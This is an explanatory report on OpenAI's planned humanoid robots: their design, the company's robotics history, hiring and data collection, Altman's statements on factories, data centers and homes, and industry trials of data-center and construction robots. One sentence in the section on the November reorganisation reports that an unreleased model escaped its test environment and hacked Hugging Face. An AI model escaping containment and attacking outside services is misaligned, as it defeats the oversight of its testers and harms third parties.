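# Where OpenAI's humanoid robots are meant to work: factories, data centers, homes and streets

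## What is OpenAI building, and why did it return to robots?

OpenAI is developing its own humanoid robot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate it publicly for the first time in 2027 (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (גינזבורג, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the robots should go first to factories and data centers, and perhaps later to homes. In November 2026 OpenAI moved its robotics staff into larger departments, saying this was meant to speed up the work.

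### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach. It usually has two arms and two legs, though some humanoids have a wheeled base instead of legs. Engineers call a robot's physical shape, such as a humanoid or an arm bolted to a bench, its form factor.

Each joint has an actuator, which is a motor packaged with gears, sensors and parts that carry away heat. It needs gears because a motor small enough to fit inside an elbow spins fast but turns weakly. A gear with ratio N multiplies the turning force, or torque, by nearly N and divides the speed by N. Even light work takes a lot of torque. To hold a 5 kg box 60 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder joint must supply about 29 newton-metres, before counting the weight of the arm. But gearing also makes the joint stiff, because the motor's inertia, as felt from outside the joint, grows with N². A heavily geared arm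 that bumps into someone therefore does not readily give way. Engineers call a joint backdrivable if an outside push can move it easily. OpenAI has advertised for an actuator designer who can balance backdrivability against torque, heat, reliability and cost.

Hands pose the same problem in less space. Some designs put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as tendons do, while many working robots use a simpler two-fingered gripper. Cameras and depth sensors give the robot a view of its surroundings, and sensors in the joints and trunk measure posture, force and tilt. The battery limits how long the robot can work unplugged and adds weight that it must carry with every step. Most two-legged robots are dynamically stable, which means they must actively balance all the time and will fall if someone cuts the power.

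The software usually has two layers. The lower layer is a fast controller on the onboard computer that compares the robot's actual movement with the intended one and corrects the motors many times a second. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to build this layer, including "state estimation", which means working out the robot's posture and speed from imperfect sensor readings. The upper layer is an AI model that takes in camera images and an instruction and chooses what to do next. It can be a specialised robot model, trained mainly on robot data to turn images and instructions into movements, or a general-purpose model trained for language, code and images. Some systems use both. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) infers from OpenAI's job advertisements that the company has chosen the layered design, with a large model for planning and a real-time system for physical control.

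In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. An intervention is when a person must correct, restart or take over a robot. A count of interventions is better evidence than a video of how much a robot does by itself. A pilot is a limited trial at a customer's site rather than routine paid use.

### Why a human shape?

Altman's main reason for choosing a humanoid shape, according to *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* (2026), is that people have designed the world for people, so a robot shaped like them should fit into it. Shelves, door handles, stairs and hand tools all suit a body of a certain height with two hands. A robot with the same reach could in principle use them without anyone rebuilding the workplace, and could move from one job to another.

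OpenAI's plans also extend beyond humanoids. Asked on the Sources podcast whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, Altman answered "Both" and added that other form factors would follow, according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*.

Robotics experts disagree about the value of the human shape. *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2024) notes that most robots in factories and warehouses are not humanoid, partly because engineers needed decades to make machines that walk well on two legs or handle small objects reliably. Whitney Rockley, a venture capitalist who backs other kinds of robot, told O'Brien in early 2024 that humanoids were still awkward and that commercial success would take decades. The machines have improved since. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility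 Robotics, raised another objection in October 2026, saying that copying the human form is the easy part and that the form may be pointless if its makers do not understand the physics behind it. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, which quotes Hurst, also reports that Skild, which sells software for many kinds of robot, gets 90% of its revenue from work with the hands and only 10% from movement of the lower body.

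Altman's argument is stronger for arms and hands at human height than for legs. On a flat floor, a wheeled base with arms can reach the same shelf, carry a heavier battery and stay upright when the power fails. A fixed arm is even simpler, if the work can be brought to it. Legs are worth adding where there are stairs, raised thresholds and clutter, which are more common in many homes than in most factories or data centers. The case for a full humanoid is therefore weakest in the places where OpenAI's robots should go first, unless the company mainly wants one design that it can later use elsewhere.

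### The robot hand and the closure of 2020

A robot that could do basic housework was one of OpenAI's earliest goals. The company included it in its research plans in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history of the robotics programme. OpenAI's researchers went on to build something much narrower, a system called Dactyl that controlled a single robot hand. In 2018 Dactyl could turn a block to a chosen position, and in October 2019 OpenAI showed it manipulating a Rubik's Cube.

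The researchers trained Dactyl in simulation, where many attempts can run at once and nothing breaks. But no simulation matches reality exactly, and a control program that depends on the simulated friction of a plastic cube may fail with a real one. OpenAI addressed this with automatic domain randomisation, in which software kept changing the friction, the object's mass and the hand's properties during training, so that the program had to learn to cope with conditions it could not predict. In the demonstration, researchers put a glove on the hand, tied up some of its fingers and nudged it with a toy giraffe. It made mistakes but kept going. *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025) reports that a solution took roughly four minutes. A separate algorithm chose the moves, and Dactyl carried them out.

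OpenAI ended this research in 2020. The public learned of it in 2021, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast, which is probably why some accounts give the later date. Zaremba blamed a shortage of data. A language model could learn from text already on the internet, but every robot demonstration took a machine, a room and somebody's time, and what one robot hand had learned might not transfer to another. Altman later told Bill Gates, "We started robots too early." He complained of "bad simulators and breaking tendons", O'Brien reports, and said the company had realized it needed "intelligence and cognition" first. Both men were describing a decision to spend money on language models, which looked like a faster route to general AI than robots.

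### From partner to builder

OpenAI returned to robotics as an investor. Its start-up fund led a funding round for the Norwegian robot maker 1X in 2023, and in February 2024 it joined a $675 million round for Figure, a Californian company developing humanoids. OpenAI also agreed to build AI models for Figure's robots. Within weeks, Figure showed a robot that could answer questions while it identified objects on a table and handed over an apple.

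Figure ended the partnership in February 2025, after a year, and said it would develop its own robot AI. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company could no more outsource its AI than its hardware, 钛媒体 reports. Whoever runs the robots also accumulates the data on how they move, where they fail and how they recover, as 宋 points out. A model supplier without its own robots would have to ask its partner for this data, the kind OpenAI had lacked in 2020.

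The break with Figure cannot fully explain OpenAI's return to robots, because OpenAI had already begun to rebuild its robotics work. In 2024 OODA Loop, relaying a Forbes report, described a new robotics team about two months old. The company was then hiring a researcher to train models for "our partners' robots", as quoted by The Robot Report. OpenAI turned to hardware in January 2025, a month before Figure left. It advertised for a sensing engineer, a mechanical engineer to work on gearboxes and motors, and a programme manager, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. The same month it filed a trademark application that mentioned "user-programmable humanoid robots", Urwin found. McKay, in *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs*, read the advertisements as hinting at production of more than a million units, but that is weak evidence of a production plan.

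In 2026 Altman said the robotics team had grown out of world simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. This kind of research trains models to predict how a physical scene will change, which is also useful for a robot that has to act in one.

In its job advertisements, OpenAI describes its motive broadly, as "general-purpose robotics" and progress toward artificial general intelligence, its name for AI with human-like breadth. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may mainly want training data. This is an inference, though it fits the company's history and how it has spent its effort so far. AI models have also changed since 2020, and can now interpret an image and an instruction without learning to do so from robot data. According to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026), Altman still calls the "brain" a harder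 problem than the body.

### The data lab and the hiring drive

The most concrete part of the programme is a San Francisco lab that produces training data. Business Insider revealed it in January 2026, and Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* quotes the main findings. The lab opened in February 2025 in the same building as OpenAI's finance team, more than quadrupled in size within a year, and employed about 100 data collectors.

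They work in three shifts, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), which relays further details from the same investigation. Each operator holds a GELLO, a 3D-printed controller whose joints match those of the robot arm. When the operator bends the controller, a Franka arm, a brand common in research labs, copies the movement while cameras record the scene. From these recordings, a model can learn to imitate how a person moved the arm in response to what the cameras saw. The first tasks were simple, such as dropping a rubber duck into a cup. Later ones included putting bread in a toaster and folding laundry. The lab also had a humanoid-like machine, but most of the data was collected with the arms.

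So the known data come mostly from arms doing household chores, even though OpenAI's first robots should work in industrial settings. Grasping and placing may carry over to industrial work, but these recordings teach a robot little about walking, balancing or carrying a load across a room. People familiar with the lab also described robotics as exploratory rather than central to the company, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

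OpenAI planned a second lab in Richmond, across the bay from San Francisco. According to 钛媒体, in March 2026 it leased a 202,000-square-foot warehouse there with an electrical supply of more than 14,000 amperes. The author takes the supply as a sign that OpenAI will train models beside the robots, and concludes that the robots are mainly for gathering data. That may be right, but the heavy wiring could also be left over from the previous tenant, which made portable batteries.

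OpenAI's job ads show that it means to collect data on an industrial scale. The *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* would run "a large managed workforce" through an outside contractor and expand across sites. The *Operations Program Manager* would track throughput, downtime and operator productivity, as a factory manager would.

Other advertisements are for work on the robot's body. The company had 11 robotics openings in May 2026 and 27 on 19 September, by 虎嗅网's count. One version of OpenAI's careers page, with 23 robotics openings, included separate posts for actuator design, actuator electromagnetics and actuator gears, along with a safety engineer, an inventory manager and a designer of soft goods (fabric and padded parts). The company is also hiring someone to design its own motors, including the stator (the fixed part) and the rotor (the spinning part). In OpenAI's *Technical Program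 Manager, Actuators*, the job is to take the actuators from early prototypes to "production readiness". OpenAI would not need most of these people if it intended only to run its software on other companies' robots.

Guy Hoffman, a robotics researcher at Cornell University, read all 27 advertisements for Business Insider and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. He saw the references to batteries and laser rangefinders as a weak sign of a mobile robot that works without a cable, but could not tell whether it would have wheels or legs. Job advertisements indicate what a company intends to do and which skills it lacks, but some of these posts may never lead to a product.

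OpenAI has not shown a prototype. It has published no height, weight, lifting capacity, speed or battery life, and it has announced no price, manufacturing partner, production target or delivery date. In January 2026 it invited American manufacturers to propose hardware parts, including motors, gearboxes and power electronics for robots. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI plans to choose suppliers in 2027, the same year as the demonstration, so the robot shown then is more likely to be hand-built than made on a production line. OpenAI has not said whether the November reorganisation will change the data lab or the work on a prototype.

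## Where and when has OpenAI said its robots will work?

Almost everything OpenAI has said about where its robots will work comes from Altman, in a recruiting post and a series of interviews. He has given only one date, 2027, for a demonstration, and has not named a year when a robot will start work in a factory, data center or home.

| Speaker and occasion | Date in 2026 | Setting | Timing | Firmness |
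|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, post on X | 31 May | Building infrastructure alongside skilled workers; later, a personal robot for everyone | Near term, then long term; no years | An aim, in a post recruiting engineers |
| Altman, Sources podcast | 1 September | Industrial infrastructure and manufacturing, ahead of households | No years | Definite about building a humanoid; the order of settings is an expectation |
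| Altman, Fortune interview | 11 September, published 12 September | Streets | Demonstration in 2027; several more years before robots are common on streets | A forecast ("I think") |
| Altman, Cheeky Pint podcast | 29 October | Chip factories, production of turbines or solar panels, construction of data centers | Relief of the computing shortage "over a long period of time" | An ambition ("we'll try") |
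| Company spokesperson, to Fortune | 13 November | None | Long term | A general commitment to robotics |

### From the May post to the October podcast

In the 31 May post, Altman sought engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. The robots would at first support skilled workers who build infrastructure. In the long term, OpenAI imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". According to The Decoder, this goal was probably many years away, and OpenAI had just announced a shift in strategy toward apps for AI agents, which have little to do with robots.

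Altman made his next statements in a conversation with the journalist Alex Heath for the first episode of the Sources podcast. Sources' *Trailer* gives the release date as 1 September. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* notes that Heath had already reported in TIME on 26 August that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoids. The article and the podcast probably draw on the same interview. Altman also said in the interview that industrial infrastructure and manufacturing would come before household use, according to humanoid.guide, which relies on a Forbes article for much of its account. Only paying subscribers can hear the full episode, which may be why so many later reports repeat the same few phrases.

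The remark about the 2027 demonstration predates October, although press reports often treat it as October news. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, which Fortune published on Saturday 12 September, Shontell (2026) writes that she met Altman "on Friday", so the interview took place on 11 September. Neither that article, which covers the dangers of AI and OpenAI's plans to sell shares, nor her summary two days later in Fortune's newsletter, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (2026), mentions robots. The remark probably comes from the hour-long recording that Fortune published with the first article.

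The remark attracted wide attention about five weeks later. Engadget ran a story on 17 October, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) presented it as an announcement. On 20 October the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 published *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), which repeats an India Today report that combined the podcast with the Fortune interview. These articles add little evidence beyond what Altman said in August and September.

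Altman said, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", and that humanoids were unlikely to become a common sight on streets for several more years. It is unclear whether he was counting from the interview or from the demonstration, but either way he did not expect this until around the end of the decade. He was describing how familiar robots would become. He did not say that OpenAI planned to put them to work on streets, and he did not mention street work in his other statements.

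Altman made his most detailed remarks about industrial work on the Cheeky Pint podcast of 29 October, with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described AI controlling robots that run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and construct data centers. He called data centers that replicate themselves in this way "within grasp". When Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labour, were holding up construction, Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". Neither phrase gives a year, but the second is the better guide to timing because it was his answer to a practical objection.

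### Who put factories and data centers first?

The commonly reported order, with factories and data centers first and perhaps homes later, is a journalists' summary based mainly on Altman's statements. The May post put infrastructure before personal robots, and in the Sources interview he added manufacturing to the first stage. On 3 September, the newsletter The Rundown described infrastructure as the proposed starting point and said personal robots might follow. On 20 October, ynet named factories and data centers as the first workplaces, attributing the details to unnamed "reports".

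OpenAI has not published this order as a roadmap. Mossalgue calls it "unconfirmed as a product roadmap", and humanoid.guide found that the company had not disclosed its humanoid's first application. A roadmap would normally give a product and a date, or at least a customer, for each stage. Altman has given a general direction, which he can change without breaking any commitment.

The summaries also don't make clear what the robots would do at a data center. In May Altman wanted them to help people build infrastructure, and in October he again talked about construction. גינזבורג instead says the first robots would help set up facilities and *operate* data centers. A construction site changes every day and has uneven ground, heavy loads and workers from several trades. A finished server hall has flat floors and identical racks, but the equipment is expensive and already running. A robot that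 could replace a failed part in a server hall might be useless on a construction site. Altman's statements support construction more clearly than operation, although the Sources interview also referred to "machines for data centers" without specifying their task.

The word "factories" is just as vague. Altman's examples on Cheeky Pint were chip factories and plants for energy equipment, which would supply OpenAI's own expansion. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week* reports that he also wants something broader, an automated factory whose robots could be told to make whatever was needed, much as a user can ask ChatGPT for any kind of text. He did not propose in either case to rent humanoids to an existing manufacturer for routine jobs such as moving boxes. That would be an easier place to start, and OpenAI may well choose it, but Altman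 has not said that it will.

Homes come last in every account, but the accounts differ on how certain it is that robots will reach them. Ynet says they will "perhaps" do so. Altman sounds surer, since he expects personal robots to become widely owned eventually, but he has not said when households could buy one.

### A data-center robot need not be a humanoid

Altman promised to build a humanoid and described his plans for infrastructure in separate statements. The May post refers simply to robots, and on Cheeky Pint he described them by the work they would do. On the Sources podcast, he answered "Both" to a question that presented humanoids and machines for data centers as alternatives. A fair reading is that OpenAI could use a wheeled machine or a set of fixed arms in a data center while it develops the humanoid for something else.

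According to Mossalgue, an OpenAI job advertisement online in early September covers robotics operations work on several forms of robot. The job mainly involves collecting training data, so the different forms may be research equipment that never leaves OpenAI's buildings. Still, a company that already runs several kinds of robot has less reason to insist on legs where wheels would work.

Altman has said that OpenAI will build a humanoid and, separately, that its robots should work on infrastructure before they enter homes. He has not said that the humanoid will do the infrastructure work. The headline claim that OpenAI's humanoids will go first to data centers combines his two statements.

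### How much does a 2027 demonstration promise?

גינזבורג takes the demonstration to be a prototype and stresses that 2027 is not the launch date of a product people can buy. Altman's phrase would also cover a short, rehearsed task in OpenAI's own laboratory with engineers standing by. Nothing he said requires the robot to work unaided, to be shown at a customer's site or to repeat the task for a whole shift.

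Tesla's experience suggests how long the next step can take. Tesla announced its Optimus humanoid in 2021 and began producing units roughly five years later, according to humanoid.guide's summary of Forbes reporting. It had still not shipped any to customers, and it missed a target of about 10,000 units for 2025. Tesla already ran large factories when it started, while OpenAI has never mass-produced a machine. However, OpenAI can now hire experienced engineers and buy components from a larger robot industry than existed in 2021. If OpenAI took as long after its first demonstration as Tesla did after its announcement, production would begin in about 2032. One company's delays are a poor basis for a forecast, but they are a reason not to treat the 2027 date as the start of deployment.

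Mossalgue suggests that prospective customers instead ask which jobs the robot completes, how often a person has to intervene, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. OpenAI has published no such figures for any robot, and Altman's talk of a "cool demo" does not commit the company to publishing them in 2027.

### The November reorganisation

On 13 November Fortune reported that OpenAI had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team, and OpenAI confirmed it. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams moved to the larger Applied organisation, which reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A spokesperson said that robotics remained a core part of the company's long-term vision and that OpenAI was still committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world.

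OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other departments, but the work has not stopped. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI ended its robotics research altogether.

The company's explanation is that its researchers began 2026 assuming that the best route to capable robots was to build on models such as Sora, its video generator. During the year, they found that they could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots. If the same model can write code and direct a robot arm, a separate group training a robot "brain" makes less sense. Guanya Shi, who works on robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably now regarded robotics as "no longer a special problem" and expected it to follow from progress in general AI, as specialised tools for programmers and lawyers had.

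That explains the researchers' move well. It explains the hardware staff's move less well, because a better general-purpose model does not give a robot a better gearbox or a cooler motor. Money may explain more of their move. OpenAI's operating loss reportedly reached $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and the company was trying to close a new funding round and preparing for a possible public offering in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and OpenAI has since dropped some projects, including Sora, to free computing power for its main products. Inside a larger department, the robot's engineers may have to compete for funding with products that already bring in revenue. They could also benefit from the department's size, as OpenAI suggests. Both motives could have played a part, and OpenAI has published no robotics budget that would show which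 mattered more.

Shao also found an empty OpenAI booth at CoRL, an academic conference on robot learning held in Austin that week. OpenAI had registered the booth, and the conference app and floor plan still listed it. This suggests that the decision came quickly, but it doesn't show how much work continues.

On 20 October, less than four weeks before news of the reorganisation, OpenAI was still advertising 27 robotics posts, some of them for manufacturing at scale, according to *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*. It was therefore probably not planning to leave hardware at that point, though it could have changed its plans within the month.

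On this evidence, OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid, though the date is less certain. Shao reports that OpenAI is currently developing the robot and that Altman's target for its first public demonstration is 2027. But the spokesperson's assurance was about general-purpose robots, which also include wheeled machines and arms, so OpenAI could keep that promise and still postpone the humanoid.

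The reorganisation also makes the robots more dependent on the progress of OpenAI's general models, which Altman has said he is prepared to slow. According to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run after an unreleased model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the September interview, Altman told Shontell he would be willing to pause or stop AI development altogether if necessary, and alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety research caught up. He did not connect any of this to robots. But if OpenAI now expects the same models to direct its machines, a long pause in developing them could delay the humanoid even if its body were ready on time.

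## What could robots do in data centers?

A data center houses thousands of computers, called servers, in tall metal racks, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Altman has spoken mainly about robots that would build data centers, but most trials so far have had robots do technicians' work in finished ones. The evidence comes from robots made by companies other than OpenAI, few of which are humanoids.

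### Inspection, drives and servers

Inspection is the easiest job to give a robot because it doesn't have to touch anything. The robot follows a fixed route through the aisles and records temperatures, leaks and warning lights. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists these patrols among the uses most likely to succeed soon, along with mapping the airflow and humidity around each row of racks. A mistake usually results in a missed fault or a false alarm.

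Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and with cables on the floor. Their cameras see only shades of grey, so they cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays a WIRED investigation. A colour camera would fix that. The trouble with corners and cables is more worrying, because moving around is supposed to be the easy part of the job.

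Swapping a failed hard drive takes more care. The robot must find the right slot among dozens, release a latch and pull the drive straight out, then slide in a new one without forcing the connector. This takes little force, but pulling the wrong drive is a serious mistake. Storage systems keep extra copies of data so that they can survive a failure, and a robot that removes a healthy drive while its neighbour is broken uses up that protection. Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports that Google has tested robots on this work, and that Partha Ranganathan, one of the company's vice-presidents, also saw a use for them in moving racks and repairing equipment.

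A server is heavy as well as fragile. To hold a 25 kg server 60 cm in front of its shoulders, a robot needs about 147 newton-metres of torque, shared between two arms, and it must keep the server level while lining up the rails. A slip can wreck the processors inside and damage the servers below. Someone also has to disconnect the power, network and cooling at the back before the server comes out, and reconnect them afterwards.

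SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms company, changed the rack instead of building a more skilful robot. SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025) describes a cable-free rack, announced in September 2025, in which a server makes all its connections as it slides into place, so the robot only has to push it in. Metal clips on the server grip a bar that carries the power. The optical and liquid-cooling connectors are "blind-mate", so they join correctly even when out of sight and slightly misaligned. The mounting also floats a little to guide the server in.

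The robot that pushes the server into the rack is a lift on wheels. It takes the server from another wheeled machine, reads a QR code to find the slot and uses lasers to position itself. Standard 19-inch servers fit the rack with an adapter. The design shows how much a better rack can reduce the skill robots need, but not yet how reliably they work, because in December 2025 SoftBank was still preparing to test the system at a data center under construction in Tomakomai, in northern Japan.

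### Cables and optical modules

Network repairs are harder, and they are common. A large data center has an enormous number of links between its machines, and many of them end in an optical transceiver, a finger-sized module that turns electrical signals into light and back. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes what happens when a link fails or starts "flapping", meaning it keeps switching between working normally and losing data.

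The technician first reseats the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back. This restarts the module and can restore a corroded electrical contact, and it works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre. One cable may contain eight or more fibres, and the technician has to inspect each one because a speck of dirt can block the light or let it through only at some temperatures. The light-carrying core of a long-distance fibre is about nine thousandths of a millimetre across. If cleaning fails, the technician replaces the transceiver and then the cable, which often means laying new fibre in the channels above and beside the racks. The last resort is to replace the switch or the server's network card.

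Each step takes little force, but the parts are packed closely together. Microsoft notes in its account of the work that cables overlap and hide one another from a camera. A technician who pushes cables aside to reach a module can disturb the links they carry and cause new faults. This matters most in AI clusters, where many processors work on a single job and spare links are too expensive to install everywhere. One failed link can take a significant fraction of the cluster offline.

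Hong and colleagues built two small robots for these repairs. One is an arm with a narrow gripper that slides between the cables, gently parts them and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab without pressing on the fibre. The other is a cleaning unit that separates the cable from the transceiver, photographs the end of each fibre without touching it, cleans whatever fails inspection and reconnects the two. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. When it cannot get a part clean, it calls for human help.

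The researchers struggled most with the variety of parts. Large data centers use tens of transceiver designs, which share standard electrical contacts but differ in the shape, stiffness and colour of the end that a person grips. Some fibre ends are cut flat and others at an eight-degree angle. People barely notice such differences, but each one can make a gripper or a vision system fail, so Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to standardise the parts.

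A robot can be useful here even if it is slow. A repair usually takes days from the first report, or hours if it is urgent, and most of that time is spent waiting for a technician. Suppose a technician needs five minutes to reseat a module but arrives the next day. A robot stationed in the same row that started at once and took twenty minutes would restore the link about a day earlier.

### What the trials have found

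The most detailed news of robots in working data centers comes from Meta. Since June 2025 it has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. TechRepublic reports that they work under supervision and are still slower than technicians. Meta is also trying a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on, and machines from ABB that reseat components at a site in Ohio. Simpler robots that move heavy racks and track inventory already operate at several sites, though workers complain that recharging wastes time and that they have to move some of the machines between buildings by hand.

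One worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but this is a guess, and no such robot exists yet. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want to install. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the start-up Exclaim Robotics, described the industry's record as "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

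Hong and colleagues grade data-center automation from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where robots make every repair without supervision. At Level 2, a robot does specialised tasks while a person watches or controls it remotely. Meta's cabling trials are roughly at this level. In 2024, the researchers placed their own work between Levels 2 and 3 and called a fully self-maintaining data center "many years away". Meta's trials ran into much the same obstacles two years later, although the AI models that interpret camera images have improved greatly since 2024. Better vision doesn't solve problems such as a gripper being too wide to fit between two cables.

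Forecasts in this field have a poor record. The market research firm Gartner (2021) predicted that half of cloud data centers would use advanced robots with AI by 2025. More recently, Data Center Frontier predicted that robots would progress from remote control to partial autonomy in basic handling tasks between January 2028 and January 2030. If that is right, OpenAI's 2027 demonstration would come before any company's robots routinely did even simple repairs.

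### Would legs help?

Almost none of these machines has legs. Meta uses arms and wheeled robots, SoftBank uses wheels, and Microsoft's researchers use small robots that could be mounted in a rack or move along a row. Hong and colleagues considered humanoids and rejected them for most tasks. Racks can be 52 units high, about 2.3 metres of equipment, and even skilled technicians struggle to remove heavy parts at head height or above. A robot with human reach would have the same trouble. Human hands are also too thick for the densest cabling, where technicians sometimes pull on a cable because they cannot get a finger to the module. Small robots with shared parts also cost less each than one large robot, and an operator can add them gradually.

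Altman's main argument for the human shape is that people have designed the world for people. That argument is weaker in large data centers, whose operators choose their own buildings and buy racks by the thousand, so they can redesign both around a simple robot. They could also benefit from halls that no person needs to enter, which could pack equipment more tightly and use less energy, according to Hong and colleagues. A human-sized robot would then be too big for the aisles.

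Four-legged robots have a role in security. According to Electronic Design's *AI's Inevitable Robotics Integration and Use by Knuckleheads*, Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, told Business Insider that interest from data centers had risen sharply over the past year. Patrols may cover stairs, kerbs and rough ground outside the server halls, where legs are useful. But patrols don't require hands, so they are a reason to use robots with legs, though not humanoids in particular.

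The data center operator Hyperscale Data plans to put 143 humanoid robots on its Michigan campus, starting with 30, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*. The Chinese company Agibot supplies the robots, and the purchase is worth $13.4 million, or about $94,000 per robot if that covers all 143. Hyperscale Data owns the subsidiary that is having the robots made, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an independent customer. Hyperscale Data expected to begin assembly in the third quarter of 2026.

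A humanoid makes the most sense in an older data center with mixed equipment, where the owner won't replace the racks and wants one machine to open doors, push carts and press buttons. Even there, a wheeled base with two arms could do most of the work.

### Building a data center

Construction robots have accomplished more, and they look even less like people. At a solar site in Louisiana that will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, ten 72-ton machines are driving nearly 1,000 steel piles into the ground a day. Built Robotics makes them by fitting ordinary construction machines with cameras, GPS and software, and they work inside marked-off areas, according to eWeek's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. The job suits a robot because it repeats one movement thousands of times at known coordinates, with nobody nearby.

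Robots can also drill the thousands of holes that a data center's concrete floor needs for the fixings that hold racks in place and the supports for overhead pipes and cables. Late or misplaced holes delay the crews who install this equipment. The toolmaker DEWALT and its partner August Robotics built a fleet of floor-drilling robots and tested them in a pilot with a large cloud company. The companies report that the robots drilled more than 90,000 holes with 99.97% accuracy (about 27 faulty holes in 90,000), worked at up to ten times the usual speed, and saved about 80 weeks across ten projects, an average of eight weeks each. Data Center Frontier expects robots to take on related tasks next, such as marking out the floor, tightening anchors and checking the finished work against the plans.

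The later stages are harder to automate. Electricians pull stiff, heavy cable through trays and tighten each connection to a set torque, because a loose one can overheat. Pipefitters join the pipes that carry coolant to the racks, where a bad joint can leak onto expensive equipment. Each connection is slightly different, many are in awkward places, and some faults appear only when the system is under load. Moving the racks in is simpler, and Meta already has robots that carry them. But somebody then has to connect the racks, and Meta considers the cabling for the newest AI systems too difficult for its robots.

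SoftBank says data centers face a severe labour shortage and rising wages for skilled technicians. Meta has started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, which is more persuasive because Meta is spending money on them. Neither company says how many jobs are unfilled or how many weeks the shortage adds to a project. The trades Meta is training are also the ones robots are furthest from replacing. That fits the more modest aim of Altman's May post, which eWeek described as "robots for builders, not butlers", better than the idea of a building site without people.

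The case for legs is stronger on a construction site than in a server hall, because the site has ladders, rubble and half-finished floors. A humanoid that could carry materials and hand over tools would be useful to an electrician. But the robots with reported results are single-purpose machines, such as a 72-ton pile driver that is useful because it isn't built like a person.

### Altman's loop

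Altman wants robots to do far more than help electricians. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, he complained that people talk a lot about AI that does AI research and very little about "self-replicating data centers". He described robot-run chip factories, power equipment and data centers. These would form a loop, because the new data centers would run more AI, which could control more robots.

Robots are beginning to help assemble AI servers. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reports that Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies, planned to put fewer than ten humanoids on a server production line in Houston in April 2026. The robots have wheeled bases, and at a trade show they moved parts and fastened screws. The servers are Nvidia GB300s, the same systems that Meta's robots cannot cable, so people still connect them.

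When John Collison raised an objection about permits and parts, Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts. Huxiu's edited Chinese version of the conversation, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), also presents the robots as a way to break supply bottlenecks, alongside OpenAI's own chips and data centers.

The reply works only if parts are scarce because factories lack workers. Another explanation is that manufacturers are afraid to expand. In the early 2000s, General Electric, Siemens and other makers of gas turbines built new factories for an expected boom in electricity demand. Demand collapsed, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted them, as *Thoughts on the AI buildout* recounts. Altman told Collison that memory chip makers also stay cautious, even when prices are high, because they remember almost going bankrupt after building too many factories. "I think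 the invisible hand is failing right now," he said, according to Constantin.

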